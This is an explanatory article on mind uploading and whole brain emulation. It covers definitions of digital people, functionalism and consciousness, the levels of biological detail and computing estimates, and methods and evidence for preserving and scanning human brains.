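# Mind uploading: whether a person could be copied into software with a full human psychology

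## What a digital person is supposed to be

Mind uploading is the proposed copying of a particular human mind into a computer program. In most proposals, technicians would scan the brain in great detail, and a computer would run a working model built from the scan. Nobody has done this for a human. If it worked, the result would be a digital person, a person who exists as running software.

Holden Karnofsky's essay *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* (2021), published on his blog Cold Takes, describes a digital person as a computer simulation of a specific human in a virtual environment. The simulation reacts to every virtual event, such as hunger, weather or an inbox, just as that human would. His companion piece, *Digital People FAQ*, explains the idea with a video game character. Madden NFL 98 contained a crude version of the football player Jerry Rice that ran, caught and dropped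 the ball roughly as the real Rice did. Karnofsky asks readers to imagine designers improving this character until it could give interviews, joke with its virtual children and file its virtual taxes exactly as the real Rice would. Karnofsky thinks the character would then have a mind that works just like Rice's.

Most of the essay is about how such people would change the world, and for that purpose Karnofsky assumes that they are conscious, have human rights and can do most of what humans can. They could hold ordinary jobs, through a robot body or by email and video call from a virtual office. As software, they could also make exact copies of themselves and run faster than a human, Karnofsky suggests "perhaps by thousands or millions of times", or slower to save on computing costs. Someone with a deadline might copy herself, give the copy half the work, and let it retire afterwards to a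 slow and cheap virtual life. Mind uploading is his central case, but he also allows for digital people who were not copied from a brain and who might not resemble today's humans much.

He says digital people are not possible today, because nobody knows how to write software that would respond to sights and sounds as one particular human would. They may turn out to be impossible, though he knows of no current reason to think so, and he thinks they will probably come eventually. He divides the work into four jobs: finding out what the key details of brain activity are, writing software that reproduces them, running it, and supplying a good enough virtual body and surroundings. He guesses that the first is the hard one and that running the software might be feasible even on 2021 hardware. The hardware guess is less certain than it sounds, because the estimate he relies on spans a factor of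 ten million. It says that matching the brain's inputs and outputs takes about 10^15 operations per second, ten times what a $10,000 computer then delivered, but its high end is 10^22, which would have cost about $1 trillion. Most of that range comes from not knowing which of the brain's operations matter.

In the Cold Takes FAQ, Karnofsky expected that digital people could arrive within a few decades. He based this on the possibility that advanced AI might speed up all of science, not on the state of neuroscience, which he thought was nowhere near ready. *Building Brains on a Computer*, an Asimov Press essay by an author of a long technical report on the field, gives a similar date, "likely in the next few decades", based on recent improvements in imaging brains and tracing their wiring.

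### What there is to copy

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, the cells that carry its signals. A neuron keeps a small voltage across its outer membrane. When signals from other cells push that voltage past a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, an electrical pulse that lasts around a thousandth of a second and travels down the cell's output fibre. The far end of the fibre meets other neurons at junctions called synapses. At most synapses, the spike triggers the release of a chemical that either pushes the receiving neuron closer to firing or holds it back. The human brain has more than 100 trillion synapses, according to the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, a set of interviews with brain researchers at MIT.

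A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, usually with the number of synapses between them. A simple brain model calculates each digital neuron's firing rate from the activity reaching it, the strength of each connection, and whether that connection excites or inhibits it. The connectome shows which neurons to connect in the model but doesn't specify many of the values the calculation needs. Researchers have long had a complete wiring diagram for the millimetre-long worm *C. elegans* but still cannot reproduce its brain activity in a computer. Davy Deng, a doctoral student who works on the problem, told the McGovern Institute that a wiring diagram alone therefore does not contain enough information to simulate a brain.

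### Emulation and simulation

Karnofsky uses the word "simulation" loosely. The technical literature uses it more narrowly, following *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that grew out of a workshop at Oxford. Sandberg and Bostrom took the word "emulation" from computer science, where it means one machine reproducing the low-level workings of another. They use "simulation" for something that matches a system's outward results, and "emulation" for something that also matches, at some chosen level of detail, the internal causes and effects that produce those results.

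They give a formal version. Describe the original system by its state x at time t, a rule f that turns the present state and the inputs I into the next state, and a rule g that turns the state into outputs O:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with its own state X and rules F and G, simulates the original if it starts from a matching state and gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within a tolerance. It emulates the original if F is also the same rule as f under a one-to-one pairing of the two systems' states. For example, if a woman multiplies three-digit numbers on paper, a program that looks up every product in a stored table simulates her, while a program that works column by column and carries digits as she does emulates her. If she has a habit of forgetting to carry, the second program will make the same mistakes, even on problems nobody has seen her do.

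A brain probably can't be emulated under the strict definition, because even three neurons can behave chaotically, with tiny differences in the starting state growing until two runs no longer agree. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a looser standard, under which the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own random noise. A copy that met this standard would do something the original might well have done. This is less than Karnofsky's "just as you would", but even a second run of the same brain couldn't be expected to match the first more closely.

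Karnofsky defines a digital person entirely by reactions, so a perfect simulation and a perfect emulation would both qualify. He proposes emulation, by scanning and modelling brains. Its appeal is that it might work without anyone understanding how the brain produces a mind. Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesise that modellers need a database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment, and that thought and behaviour would follow. In *Imagining yourself as a digital person (two sketches)*, Karnofsky infers from this that a digital person could change her body at will but perhaps not her personality, since nobody would know which part of the model to alter.

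*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) adopts the 2008 distinction and makes it stricter. In the report, an emulation implements the same internal causal dynamics as its target and so "behaves like the original for the same underlying reasons". The report contrasts this with a language model trained on someone's diary, which can copy the writer's style and opinions but would most likely invent an answer about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out.

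They also propose a floor, which they call a minimal brain emulation: the least a model must have before it counts as an emulation at all. They set it on seven scales:

- how accurate the wiring is, from random connections to a complete, verified connectome
- how much of the nervous system the model includes
- how many cell types it distinguishes
- how much plasticity it has, that is, lasting change in neurons and synapses through activity, on which learning depends
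- how finely it models each neuron
- how many neuromodulators it includes, chemicals such as dopamine that change how many neurons respond at once
- how fine its time steps are

A model can meet the minimum standard and still be inaccurate. Zanichelli and colleagues measure faithfulness separately, by how well the model's predictions match a biological reference. Other researchers use the term "whole brain" inconsistently, but Zanichelli and colleagues apply it only to models that include at least 90% of the neurons in the brain being copied. This threshold counts only neurons, so a model could meet it even if every connection were wrong.

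### Functionalism, substrate independence and consciousness

Philosophers disagree about whether even a faithful emulation of a brain would have mental states. Functionalism is the view that mental states are defined by what they do, whatever they are made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a deliberately simple version of the usual example, pain, in which bodily injury tends to cause pain, and pain tends to produce anxiety, a belief that something is wrong with the body, a wish for the pain to stop, and wincing or moaning. For a functionalist, anything with an internal state that fills this role is in pain, whether that state consists of nerve activity or of currents in silicon. The rival identity theory equates each type of mental state with a type of neural state, which seems to rule out pain in anything whose brain is unlike ours.

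Substrate independence is the claim that a mind can exist in any material that carries out the right processes. Bostrom (2003) called it a common assumption in the philosophy of mind. In his version, a system can have conscious experiences if it implements the right computational structures and processes, and silicon processors could in principle implement them. Godfrey-Smith (2023), however, doubts that experience like ours could exist in a variety of non-biological forms, and *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism* argues against substrate independence on physical grounds. A functionalist can also doubt that a digital computer could fill the required functional roles, so an argument for functionalism does not by itself show that a mind could run on a computer.

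Consciousness here means having subjective experience, so that there is something it is like to be the system. The Cold Takes FAQ gives the example of a digital person who puts a virtual hand on a virtual stove. The model receives signals for burning, processes them, and sends out signals that make the mouth cry "Ow!" and the hand jerk away. An engineer could trace every step and still ask whether it hurt. Karnofsky believes it would hurt, and defends this with two thought experiments, one about replacing neurons one at a time and one about arguing with a digital copy of himself.

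Sandberg and Bostrom hold that engineers could build an emulation that fills a human social role without any strong metaphysical assumption being true. Only the further claim that the emulation has experiences assumes that different physical systems can have the same mental state. Sandberg and Bostrom add that enough apparent success would be persuasive evidence for that assumption. This seems too hasty, since an emulation that behaved perfectly but felt nothing would look just as successful.

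### Four questions in one claim

Someone who says that a program is a digital person, copied from a particular human, is making several claims at once. They answer to four questions:

1. Does the program work as the brain did?
2. Does it have a human's psychological richness, meaning the range and depth of memory, learning, emotion, motives, relationships and self-understanding found in a human adult?
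3. Is it conscious?
4. Is it the same person as the human it came from?

An emulation could have a full human psychology without being a copy of any particular person. Sandberg and Bostrom's success criteria separate the two. Their lowest grade of working emulation needs only to produce the right kind of basic brain activity, such as the slow waves of deep sleep. A higher grade, the species-generic emulation, has the full range of human behaviour and the full capacity to learn. Suppose a laboratory built one from the averaged data of a thousand donors. It could make friends, learn a trade and grieve, and it would have every feature of human psychology that anyone could test for. But it would not be any of the donors, and a donor who had paid to survive in this form would have been cheated. To copy an individual, an emulation must also resemble that person's brain more closely than any other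 and keep most of that person's memories and skills.

On identity, Sandberg and Bostrom ask whether the emulation is the original person, or a continuation in which that person survives, so that the original could rationally care about its future as her own. The question is pressing because of how the copying is done. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes two methods, gradually replacing parts of the brain or scanning it and loading the result into a computer. In the first of Karnofsky's sketches, Alice chooses scanning. A clinic anaesthetises her, removes her brain and slices it up, and a digital Alice wakes on a virtual mountainside without her back pain. She is sure she is the same person, though a friend she talks to on a video call is unsure.

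Few writers address all four questions. Karnofsky mostly assumes the answers on consciousness and human abilities, and he answers "Sort of, but it doesn't really matter much" when asked whether his digital copy would be him. That is reasonable in an essay about economic growth and space settlement, but it doesn't help Alice. Sandberg and Bostrom list consciousness and identity among their criteria but decline to examine them. Zanichelli and colleagues leave out both consciousness and the preservation of personality. So even a good technical result in this field is usually evidence on only the first question.

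Psychological richness includes both what a system can do and what it experiences, and the word "emotion" covers both. Testers can observe whether a system recalls a wedding, learns from an insult, keeps a promise when that is inconvenient, or understands why it lost its temper. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a demanding check of this sort, a personalised Turing test, which an emulation passes if people who knew the original person cannot tell which of the two is replying. Having a human's range of experience takes more than being conscious, since a program might be conscious and feel only a dim, constant hunger. A system's abilities can also be a poor guide to its experience. In a footnote to the Cold Takes FAQ, Karnofsky imagines a future in which some software has human-level abilities and no experience, while other software has experiences that matter morally and very few skills.

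## Choosing how much of the brain's detail to copy

Anyone who wants to emulate a brain has to decide what to leave out. A model's level of detail is the finest biological feature it represents. A model of a few hundred brain regions would lose most of what makes one person different from another, and nobody expects to track every atom. Sandberg and Bostrom set out eleven levels, adapted from a scheme that John Fiala presented at their workshop.

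For most of the levels, they estimated how much memory a computer would need to store the state of a human brain, and how fast it would have to be to run the brain in real time. They gave speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), a standard measure of how fast a computer does arithmetic.

| Level | Finest feature in the model | Memory (bytes) | Speed (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Modules for mental functions, as in classic AI | no estimate | no estimate |
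| 2 | Brain regions and their connections | 3 × 10^7 | no estimate |
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 5 × 10^13 | 10^15 |
| 4 | Single spiking neurons and their synapses | 8 × 10^15 | 10^18 |
| 5 | Ion channels, voltages and currents | 10^16 | 10^22 |
| 6 | Concentrations of small molecules | 10^18 | 10^25 |
| 7 | Concentrations of proteins, gene activity | 10^19 | 10^26 |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | 10^20 | 10^27 |
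| 9 | Positions of complexes within the cell | 10^21 | 10^30 |
| 10 | Single molecules | 3 × 10^26 | 10^43 |
| 11 | Quantum interactions | no estimate | no estimate |

Ion channels are pores in the neuron's membrane that let charged atoms through and so produce the spike. At level 5 the modeller divides each neuron into short segments, called compartments, and calculates the voltage and currents in each one. This needs only slightly more memory than level 4 but about ten thousand times the computing speed.

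The coarse levels take little computing power, but nobody knows enough to build them. A level 1 model, for example, would require understanding how the mind works. At level 10 the mechanics is well understood, but the modeller needs the type and position of about 10^25 molecules. Sandberg and Bostrom hope a level in between will work. In an informal poll, most people at the workshop expected levels 4 to 6 to be enough. Two were more hopeful about coarser models, and two thought early emulations might need level 8 or 9. The poll is weak evidence because the group was small and had come to Oxford because it took the project seriously. Zanichelli and colleagues still listed the required level of detail as unresolved in 2025.

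### Scale separation

A modeller can safely ignore fine detail only if a simpler rule captures what that detail does at the coarser level. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation. For example, a programmer can predict what a computer chip will do from the ones and zeros alone, even though the electric currents inside it fluctuate all the time. A turbulent fluid lacks scale separation, so nobody can predict its large swirls without calculating the small ones too.

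Emulation depends on the brain, like the chip, having some level of detail at which a computer can copy it. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if no such level exists.

Scale separation can hold even when small things have large effects. Experimenters have influenced an animal's sensory decisions by stimulating a single neuron. This is a problem for level 3, which only models averages over groups of neurons, but not for level 4, since a model of every neuron would include the extra spikes and could pass on their effects.

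Synapses are harder to simplify. About 200 kinds of molecule take part in changing a synapse's strength, but many may be backups for a few basic jobs, such as starting a change and maintaining it. If so, a handful of numbers per synapse could replace all 200. Sandberg and Bostrom think a single number for strength is very likely too simple and a handful would cover most of what experimenters have observed, but they don't know whether some kinds of learning need the full chemistry. The receiving side of a synapse also contains so few molecules that chance affects how it behaves, and a rule based on average concentrations can go wrong. A rule that includes the right amount of randomness might still work without tracking each molecule.

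The brain's own noise is a reason to expect that detail below some level needn't be copied. The brain couldn't reliably use differences smaller than the noise from heat and unreliable synapses. A number stored with M bits has a signal-to-noise ratio of about 20 log₁₀(2^M) decibels, roughly 6 decibels per bit, so a programmer can add bits until the rounding error is smaller than that noise. This answers the common objection that brains are continuous and computers are not. Sandberg and Bostrom also think it very unlikely that an emulation needs level 11, the quantum level. By one calculation, delicate quantum states in neurons would last at most 10^-13 seconds, about ten orders of magnitude too short to affect a spike.

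How much detail a modeller can leave out also depends on how long the emulation has to run. Some brain regions grow new neurons in adulthood, which takes more than a week. Sandberg and Bostrom would leave this growth out of an emulation meant to run for a few days, but not necessarily one meant to run for years.

### What may matter besides the wiring

Dendrites are the branches on which a neuron receives most of its input. The simplest spiking models treat the whole cell as a single point that adds up its inputs. In real dendrites, inputs that arrive close together on one branch can have a larger effect than the same inputs spread across the cell, so a branch can do some calculation of its own. Zanichelli and colleagues report that two to five compartments per neuron may often be enough to capture the main effects, though highly detailed models can use hundreds.

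Gap junctions are channels that let current flow between neurons without any chemical release. Including them makes a model much slower to run, because joined cells affect each other continuously, not just when one fires.

Glia are brain cells other than neurons. They pass waves of calcium to one another and can excite or inhibit nearby neurons, though researchers long thought they only supported them. Sandberg and Bostrom rated glia as only a "possible" requirement for emulation. Including them in fine detail would require at least ten times the storage, but computing needs would grow less because glial signals take seconds.

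Neuromodulators are a stronger candidate for inclusion, since they affect mood as well as learning and perception. Researchers knew of more than 200 in 2008, and Sandberg and Bostrom expected about 50 more transmitters to be found, based on the human genome. Neuromodulators can also affect cells that the wiring diagram doesn't show as connected. In simulations, cells could detect the dopamine from a single release up to 20 micrometres away, well beyond the synapse that released it.

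Finally, a model could include the states of proteins inside each cell. A cell can switch many of its proteins on or off by attaching a small chemical group, and a protein with several such switches can be in many different states. Long-term changes in synapses also require changes in gene activity, so a model that left out both protein states and gene activity might think normally for an hour but fail to form lasting memories. Some writers think living chemistry also matters for consciousness, which is a separate question from what the model can do.

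Sandberg and Bostrom propose testing which features can be left out by first building a "gold standard" model of a small piece of brain at the highest possible resolution. Researchers would then simplify one feature at a time and note when the simplified model becomes noticeably different from the original. For example, they could replace all the chemistry of a synapse with four numbers and give both versions the same inputs. If the two versions differed no more than the same living tissue differs between two runs, the model could leave out the chemistry.

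That result would be only as reliable as the gold standard. If its builders had left out glia, the test could not show that glia matter. The length of the test matters too, because a protein that changes nothing in ten seconds of activity may affect what an animal remembers a month later. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want researchers to begin with whole small animals (the worm *C. elegans*, the young zebrafish and the fruit fly) and to collect activity, wiring and molecular data from the same individuals. Researchers could then see which data a model needs to predict how the animal responds, including when they interfere with particular neurons. This seems the right place to start, though a feature that a fly doesn't need might still matter in a human.

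### How complicated one neuron is

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, measured how complex a single neuron's processing of its inputs is. They fed patterns of incoming spikes to a detailed computer model of a large neuron from the rat's cortex, which included its full dendrites and many types of ion channel. They then trained artificial neural networks, which pass numbers through successive layers of simple units, to predict millisecond by millisecond when the modelled neuron would fire. The networks needed five to eight layers to do this well.

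Most of this depth came from a synaptic receptor called NMDA, which passes more current when the membrane around it is already partly excited. This is one way neighbouring inputs on a branch can strengthen each other. When the researchers removed these receptors from the model, a network with a single hidden layer between its input and output was enough.

The deep networks in this study were trained to copy a model of a neuron, not a living neuron, so they could not pick up anything the model lacked. The strengths of the modelled synapses were fixed, so the study did not cover learning. The number of layers measures how hard the task is for one kind of program. The original model produced the same spikes from equations for channels and currents, without any deep network. The result therefore does not prove that every neuron is a deep network, or that an emulation would need one for each cell,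 although people sometimes cite it for these claims.

The trained network only simulates the neuron, since its internal steps are different. It might still be usable in a brain emulation. If other cells respond only to a neuron's spikes, they would respond to the network in the same way. But a neuron also changes with experience, and the replacement would have to change in the same way.

Human neurons may be more complicated than rat neurons. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* compares how well artificial neural networks of the same width could copy models of one representative human neuron and one rat neuron from the same layers of the cortex. At every depth, the network predicted the human neuron less accurately. The paper attributes this to human neurons' larger, more branched dendrites and steeper responses through their NMDA receptors.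 The amount of detail needed to copy a rat neuron may therefore not be enough for a human one.

### A worked estimate for a human brain

Suppose that level 4 is enough. Round the brain's 86 billion neurons up to 10^11, and give each one 10^4 synapses and an average of one spike per second. Assume that each spike arriving at a synapse costs 10 arithmetic operations. Finally, allow 8 bytes of memory per synapse, as Sandberg and Bostrom do, 4 to record which cells it connects and 4 for its current state. Then:

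- synapses: 10^11 × 10^4 = 10^15
- spikes arriving at synapses each second: 10^15 × 1 = 10^15
- operations per second: 10^15 × 10 = 10^16
- memory: 10^15 × 8 = 8 × 10^15 bytes, or 8 petabytes

The neurons themselves add little to this. Simulating a simple spiking neuron takes between 4 and 40 operations per millisecond, so simulating all the brain's neurons takes at most 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

This estimate assumes an event-driven program, which updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. A time-driven program updates every synapse at every time step, whether or not a spike has arrived. At a thousand steps per second, this requires 10^15 × 10 × 1,000 = 10^19 FLOP/s. Sandberg and Bostrom use these same numbers for level 4 but print the total as 10^18, apparently by mistake. Many programs use steps of a tenth of a millisecond, which would raise the requirement to 10^20 FLOP/s.

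The numbers also vary a great deal between authors, even when they include the same amount of biological detail. Among the level 4 estimates that Sandberg and Bostrom collected, one author assumes 10^10 neurons with 1,000 synapses each, firing 10 times a second, and gets 10^14. Another assumes up to 10^11 neurons with 10^4 synapses each, firing 1,000 times a second, and gets 10^18.

If ion channels matter, Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that the simulation would need 10^22 FLOP/s. They assume one compartment per synapse, or 10^15 in all, and 1,000 operations per compartment at each of 10,000 steps per second. But the 1,000 operations seem to cover a whole millisecond, which is ten steps, so 10^21 may be closer. A large simulation from 2006 offers a rough check. An IBM supercomputer with a nominal speed of 11.5 trillion operations per second took 5,942 seconds to simulate one second of activity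 in 22 million neurons with 11 billion synapses. That is about 6 million operations per synapse for each simulated second, most of them spent on the synapses themselves. At that rate, 10^15 synapses would need 6 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

Some of this computation may be avoidable. The standard ion channel equations take about 1,200 operations per millisecond for one compartment. The mathematician Eugene Izhikevich reduced them to a two-variable model that takes about 13 and still reproduces the main firing patterns of real neurons. This looks like scale separation inside a single cell. But according to Zanichelli and colleagues, the Izhikevich model can need hundreds or even thousands of operations when it runs at high accuracy, so the reduction may be much smaller.

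A level 6 model needs ten times as many compartments and includes the concentrations of about 100 substances in each, which raises the total to 10^25. The choice of level is the most uncertain part of the estimate.

### Memory and the links between chips

Sandberg and Bostrom expected storage to be fairly easy and processing speed to be the harder problem. They calculated that a million dollars would buy enough speed for level 4 by 2019 if supercomputer prices followed their trend, or by 2042 on the slower trend for ordinary computers. The faster forecast was much too optimistic. El Capitan, an American supercomputer that Zanichelli and colleagues use as a reference, runs at about 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s, but machines of its class typically cost around $600 million.

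Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that memory and the links between chips are now the main limits. In recent decades, peak processing speed has roughly tripled every two years, while the speed of reading from memory has grown by a factor of only 1.6 and the speed of sending data between chips by 1.4. This gap slows brain models more than many programs because brain models do very little arithmetic on each piece of data. In the worked estimate, the computer fetches 8 bytes for every 10 operations, and each spike has to reach 10,000 synapses that may be on thousands of different chips.

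El Capitan has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, so the worked estimate's 8 petabytes would not fit, even though the 10^16 FLOP/s it requires is less than 1% of the machine's speed. Colossus, a cluster that the AI company xAI built from 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, has about 8 petabytes of fast memory (80 gigabytes per chip) and a theoretical speed of more than 10^20 FLOP/s at the low precision used for AI. The emulation would fill the cluster's memory but use only about a ten-thousandth of its arithmetic capacity. The time-driven version, at a thousand steps per second, would use about a tenth of that capacity if the chips could get the data in time, which they probably could not.

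Event-driven programs would reduce the traffic, but they are still uncommon on the chips used for AI. The saving comes mostly from the synapses, because neurons receive spikes so often. A neuron with 10,000 synapses, each carrying one spike a second, receives 10,000 spikes a second, so updating it whenever a spike arrives takes as much work as updating it every tenth of a millisecond. Special chips built for event-driven models still have little capacity. Intel's Hala Point system has 128 billion synapses, about 1/8,000 of the number in the worked estimate.

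Zanichelli and colleagues consider two cases of their own, a simpler one with single-point neurons and another with five-compartment neurons and synapses whose strength changes briefly with use. They find that a human emulation of the second kind would need a cluster close to the scale of Colossus. They also report that Lu and colleagues (2024) have already run a human-scale model on 14,000 graphics processors. These results don't show that the hardware for a digital person exists, because both of Zanichelli and colleagues' cases leave out neuromodulators, glia and lasting changes in synapses. Without those lasting changes, an emulation could not form new long-term memories.

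Zanichelli and colleagues repeat a 2008 upper estimate of 1.12 × 10^28 bits of storage, which seems to be a misprint. The estimate's stated inputs are 10^11 neurons, 10^4 compartments per neuron and 14 bytes per compartment, which multiply to 1.12 × 10^17 bits, or 14 petabytes.

### Matching what a brain can do

Many published figures for the brain's computing power are estimates of how much would be enough to do the tasks a brain can do, rather than to copy a person. Carlsmith (2020) made one such estimate in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulting more than 30 experts and comparing four methods. He found figures between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s plausible. In the summary published by his employer, the funder Open Philanthropy, he judged it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough.

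A program can do a task without working the way a brain does. A pocket calculator multiplies two numbers with very little computation, while an emulation of a woman multiplying them on paper has to run her whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's power at 10^14 instructions per second by working out how many instructions a computer needs to process images as the retina does, then scaling up to the size of the brain. If he was right, a computer of that speed could be as capable as a person, given software that hasn't been invented yet, but it might be thousands of times too slow to emulate anyone.

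Estimates of memory show the same gap. Thomas Landauer calculated from psychological experiments that people take in about 2 bits of lasting memory per second while awake, or roughly 1.5 × 10^9 bits (less than 200 megabytes) over a lifetime. The worked estimate is 8 petabytes, about 40 million times as much, because nobody knows how to find and copy those memories without copying the brain's synapses.

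## Preserving and scanning a brain

MRI and other scans of a living head can't pick out single neurons, let alone the synapses between them. To map a brain's wiring, researchers have to work on a dead one. They proceed in six steps:

1. They pump a fixative, usually formaldehyde or glutaraldehyde, through the blood vessels. It bonds neighbouring proteins together, which stops decay and holds the cells in place.
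2. If the brain has to wait, they add antifreeze and store it cold.
3. They cut the brain into sections, often only tens of nanometres thick. Alternatively, they soak thicker slices in a gel that swells in water and stretches the tissue with it, a method called expansion microscopy.
4. They image every section, using an electron microscope for the thin ones or a light microscope for the expanded ones.
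5. Software lines up the images and traces each neuron's outline from one to the next.
6. People proofread the tracing, looking for places where the software has split one neuron in two or joined two neurons together.

A synapse is typically about 100 nanometres wide, too small to see with an ordinary light microscope. Expanding the tissue twentyfold makes the synapse 2 micrometres wide, which is large enough to see with a light microscope.

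Fixation also distorts the tissue a little. In *Ultrastructural analysis of adult mouse neocortex comparing aldehyde perfusion with cryo fixation*, Korogod, Petersen and Knott (2015) found that chemically fixed mouse cortex had less space between its cells and fewer docked vesicles than cortex frozen rapidly under high pressure. Docked vesicles are packets of transmitter ready for release at a synapse, so a modeller who estimated a synapse's strength by counting them would have to correct for the loss.

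### Why scanning destroys the brain

Fixation permanently stops all activity in the brain, and slicing then takes it apart, so present methods can't copy a living person and leave that person alive. Whether a later emulation would count as survival is a separate question. Researchers can't repeat a failed scan. In a mouse study they can use another mouse, but when they are trying to copy a particular person, no other brain will do. They must also record whatever they want to know about the living brain before they fix it, and they can't run the original beside the emulation to see where the two differ.

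Nobody can yet emulate a human brain, so anyone who dies soon and wants to be copied would need their brain to be preserved for decades or longer.

### Aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation

Freezing a brain without protection fills it with ice crystals, which damage the cells. Antifreeze chemicals called cryoprotectants prevent this, but they pull water out of the brain and shrink it. In 2015 Aurelia Song, then at the company 21st Century Medicine, combined cryoprotectants with the other existing approach, chemical fixation. She first fixed the brain with an aldehyde so that its structure could withstand the cryoprotectant, which she then added slowly. The method is called aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation.

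Fight Aging!'s *21st Century Medicine Wins the Small Mammal Brain Preservation Prize* (2016) reproduces the published abstract, which describes the procedure in rabbits and pigs. The experimenters fixed the brains with glutaraldehyde, raised the concentration of ethylene glycol to 65% over several hours, and cooled the brains to -135°C, where the fluid inside solidified as a glass instead of ice. After rewarming, the synapses were crisp under the electron microscope and the neurons' fibres were easy to trace.

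In *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation*, Song describes how Ken Hayworth, the neuroscientist who started the foundation, watched her preserve a rabbit and a pig over three days. He put tamper-proof stickers on the samples whenever he left them, then cut and imaged samples from randomly chosen regions himself. He and Sebastian Seung, another specialist in mapping the brain's wiring, traced neurons through the images and awarded Song the foundation's prizes. The foundation wasn't a disinterested judge, since it had helped pay for the experiments, according to its *21st Century Medicine’s Aldehyde-Stabilized Cryopreservation*. But it released all the images and data. The result applies only to the sampled pieces, because nobody could image a whole pig brain.

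Song had started the procedure while the animals were alive but unconscious, which the law does not allow with people. Her company, Nectome, has since adapted it to begin after the heart stops, for terminally ill patients who choose a physician-assisted death. Nectome's 2026 preprint, *Ultrastructural preservation of a whole large mammal brain* (summarised online by the Lifeboat Foundation), reports traceable pig brains under these conditions. It also reports that the fine structure is lost unless technicians begin washing out the blood within about 14 minutes. Song gives a limit of 12 minutes, based on experiments with rats, and reports finishing the surgery on one pig in four and a half minutes. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and Nectome sells preservation. Hoodline's *Portland brain freezing startup plots leap from pig to people* (2026) reports that the company is preparing to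 offer the service to terminally ill people. Sceptics quoted in Live Science's *Jensen Huang AGI claim and major leap to reanimation after death* thought the pig experiment was closer to very good embalming than to a way of restoring life. This objection matters less for uploading, which needs the brain to be readable but does not require reviving it.

According to the preprint, its storage method should keep a brain stable for thousands of years. In a demonstration for an outside investor, Song kept half of a preserved rat brain at -32°C and the other half at 60°C for 12 hours, and the two halves looked almost identical. In *Brain Freeze*, Song and Dever use the rule that chemical reactions run half as fast for every 10°C of cooling. By that rule, 12 hours at 60°C is equivalent to about eight days at room temperature, or nearly ten months at -32°C, so the test provides little evidence about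 storage over thousands of years.

Other researchers are trying to vitrify brains (turn them to glass) without fixing them first, which would leave more of the chemistry working. A 2026 preprint, *Ultrastructural and Histological Cryopreservation of Mammalian Brains by Vitrification*, reports preserving the fine structure of whole rabbit brains this way. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *Honey, I shrunk the brain*, points out that the researchers have yet to trace the wiring across randomly sampled regions, as Hayworth did with Song's brains.

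### What delay does to the tissue

Most people don't die with a surgical team ready to preserve their brain. The best-preserved human brain Song has seen came from a 46-year-old man with ALS, a fatal nerve disease, who had chosen an assisted death. She began pumping in fixative about 90 minutes after he died. It didn't reach some regions, and Hayworth judged that the wiring couldn't be traced even in a region that was well supplied.

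McKenzie, Keberle and colleagues (2026), in *Expansion microscopy of banked brain tissue*, examined six human and two dog brains whose preservation began between 40 minutes and 91 hours after death. All eight contained rounded empty spaces, probably swollen parts of glial cells, and the spaces were larger and more numerous after longer delays. Synapses were still easy to see in every sample. But making a wiring map also requires tracing the thin fibre from each synapse back to its cell, and the group's earlier work suggested that damage after death hides thin fibres in particular.

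*Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, a 2025 survey by McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, asked 22 people who work in preservation when it would become impossible to trace at least 95% of synapses to their cells. Most thought this would become as likely as not between three hours and five days after cardiac arrest. These estimates are far longer than Nectome's 14 minutes because respondents had to assume prompt cooling and future imaging technology, and ignore the difficulty of pumping in fixative. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that people in this field are likely to be optimistic.

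Brain banks, which store donated brains for research, usually keep them in fixative. The shape of the cells lasts for decades, but some proteins gradually stop binding the antibodies that researchers use to label them. Cold storage might prevent that. For *Cryopreservation of aldehyde-fixed whole brains* (2026), Garrood, Keberle and colleagues soaked three fixed human brains in cryoprotectant and tracked it with CT scans. The cryoprotectant took about nine months to spread evenly through a whole brain. In an earlier test on small pieces of dog brain, the team had allowed too little soaking time before freezing, and ice damaged the white matter.

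### Would a preserved brain still contain its memories?

Preserving a brain for uploading is useful only if its memories don't depend on activity that stops at death, and there is good evidence that long-term memories don't. Surgeons sometimes cool patients until the brain's electrical activity stops, and the patients still have their old memories when they wake. It is less clear which structures hold the memories. When cooled, mature neurons in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, lose many of the small spines on which synapses sit. The spines grow back in the same places when the neurons are warmed. A scan of a brain preserved before they grow back could miss them, though something else in the cell evidently records where they were.

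Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists, 33 of whom had published on the physical basis of memory and 279 of whom had contributed to a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. Respondents estimated the probability that a brain successfully preserved by Song's method "would retain sufficient information to theoretically decode at least some long-term memories". The median answer was 41%, but the answers had two peaks, near 75% and near 10%, so few respondents may have believed the median figure. The memory specialists were less hopeful, with a median of 30% against 50% for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant.

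Respondents also estimated the probability of creating a whole brain emulation that reproduced the original animal's long-term memory behaviour. The median estimate was 40% if researchers had the preserved brain and recordings of activity from other members of the species, and 62% if they had also recorded from that animal's brain cells while it was alive.

About 70% of the neuroscientists surveyed agreed that long-term memory consists mainly of lasting changes in connections and their strengths. But only 46% agreed that anyone could, even in theory, read a specific memory from a static snapshot of the whole brain, including its molecules, and 32% disagreed. When asked what else might be needed, respondents most often chose measurements of changing brain activity.

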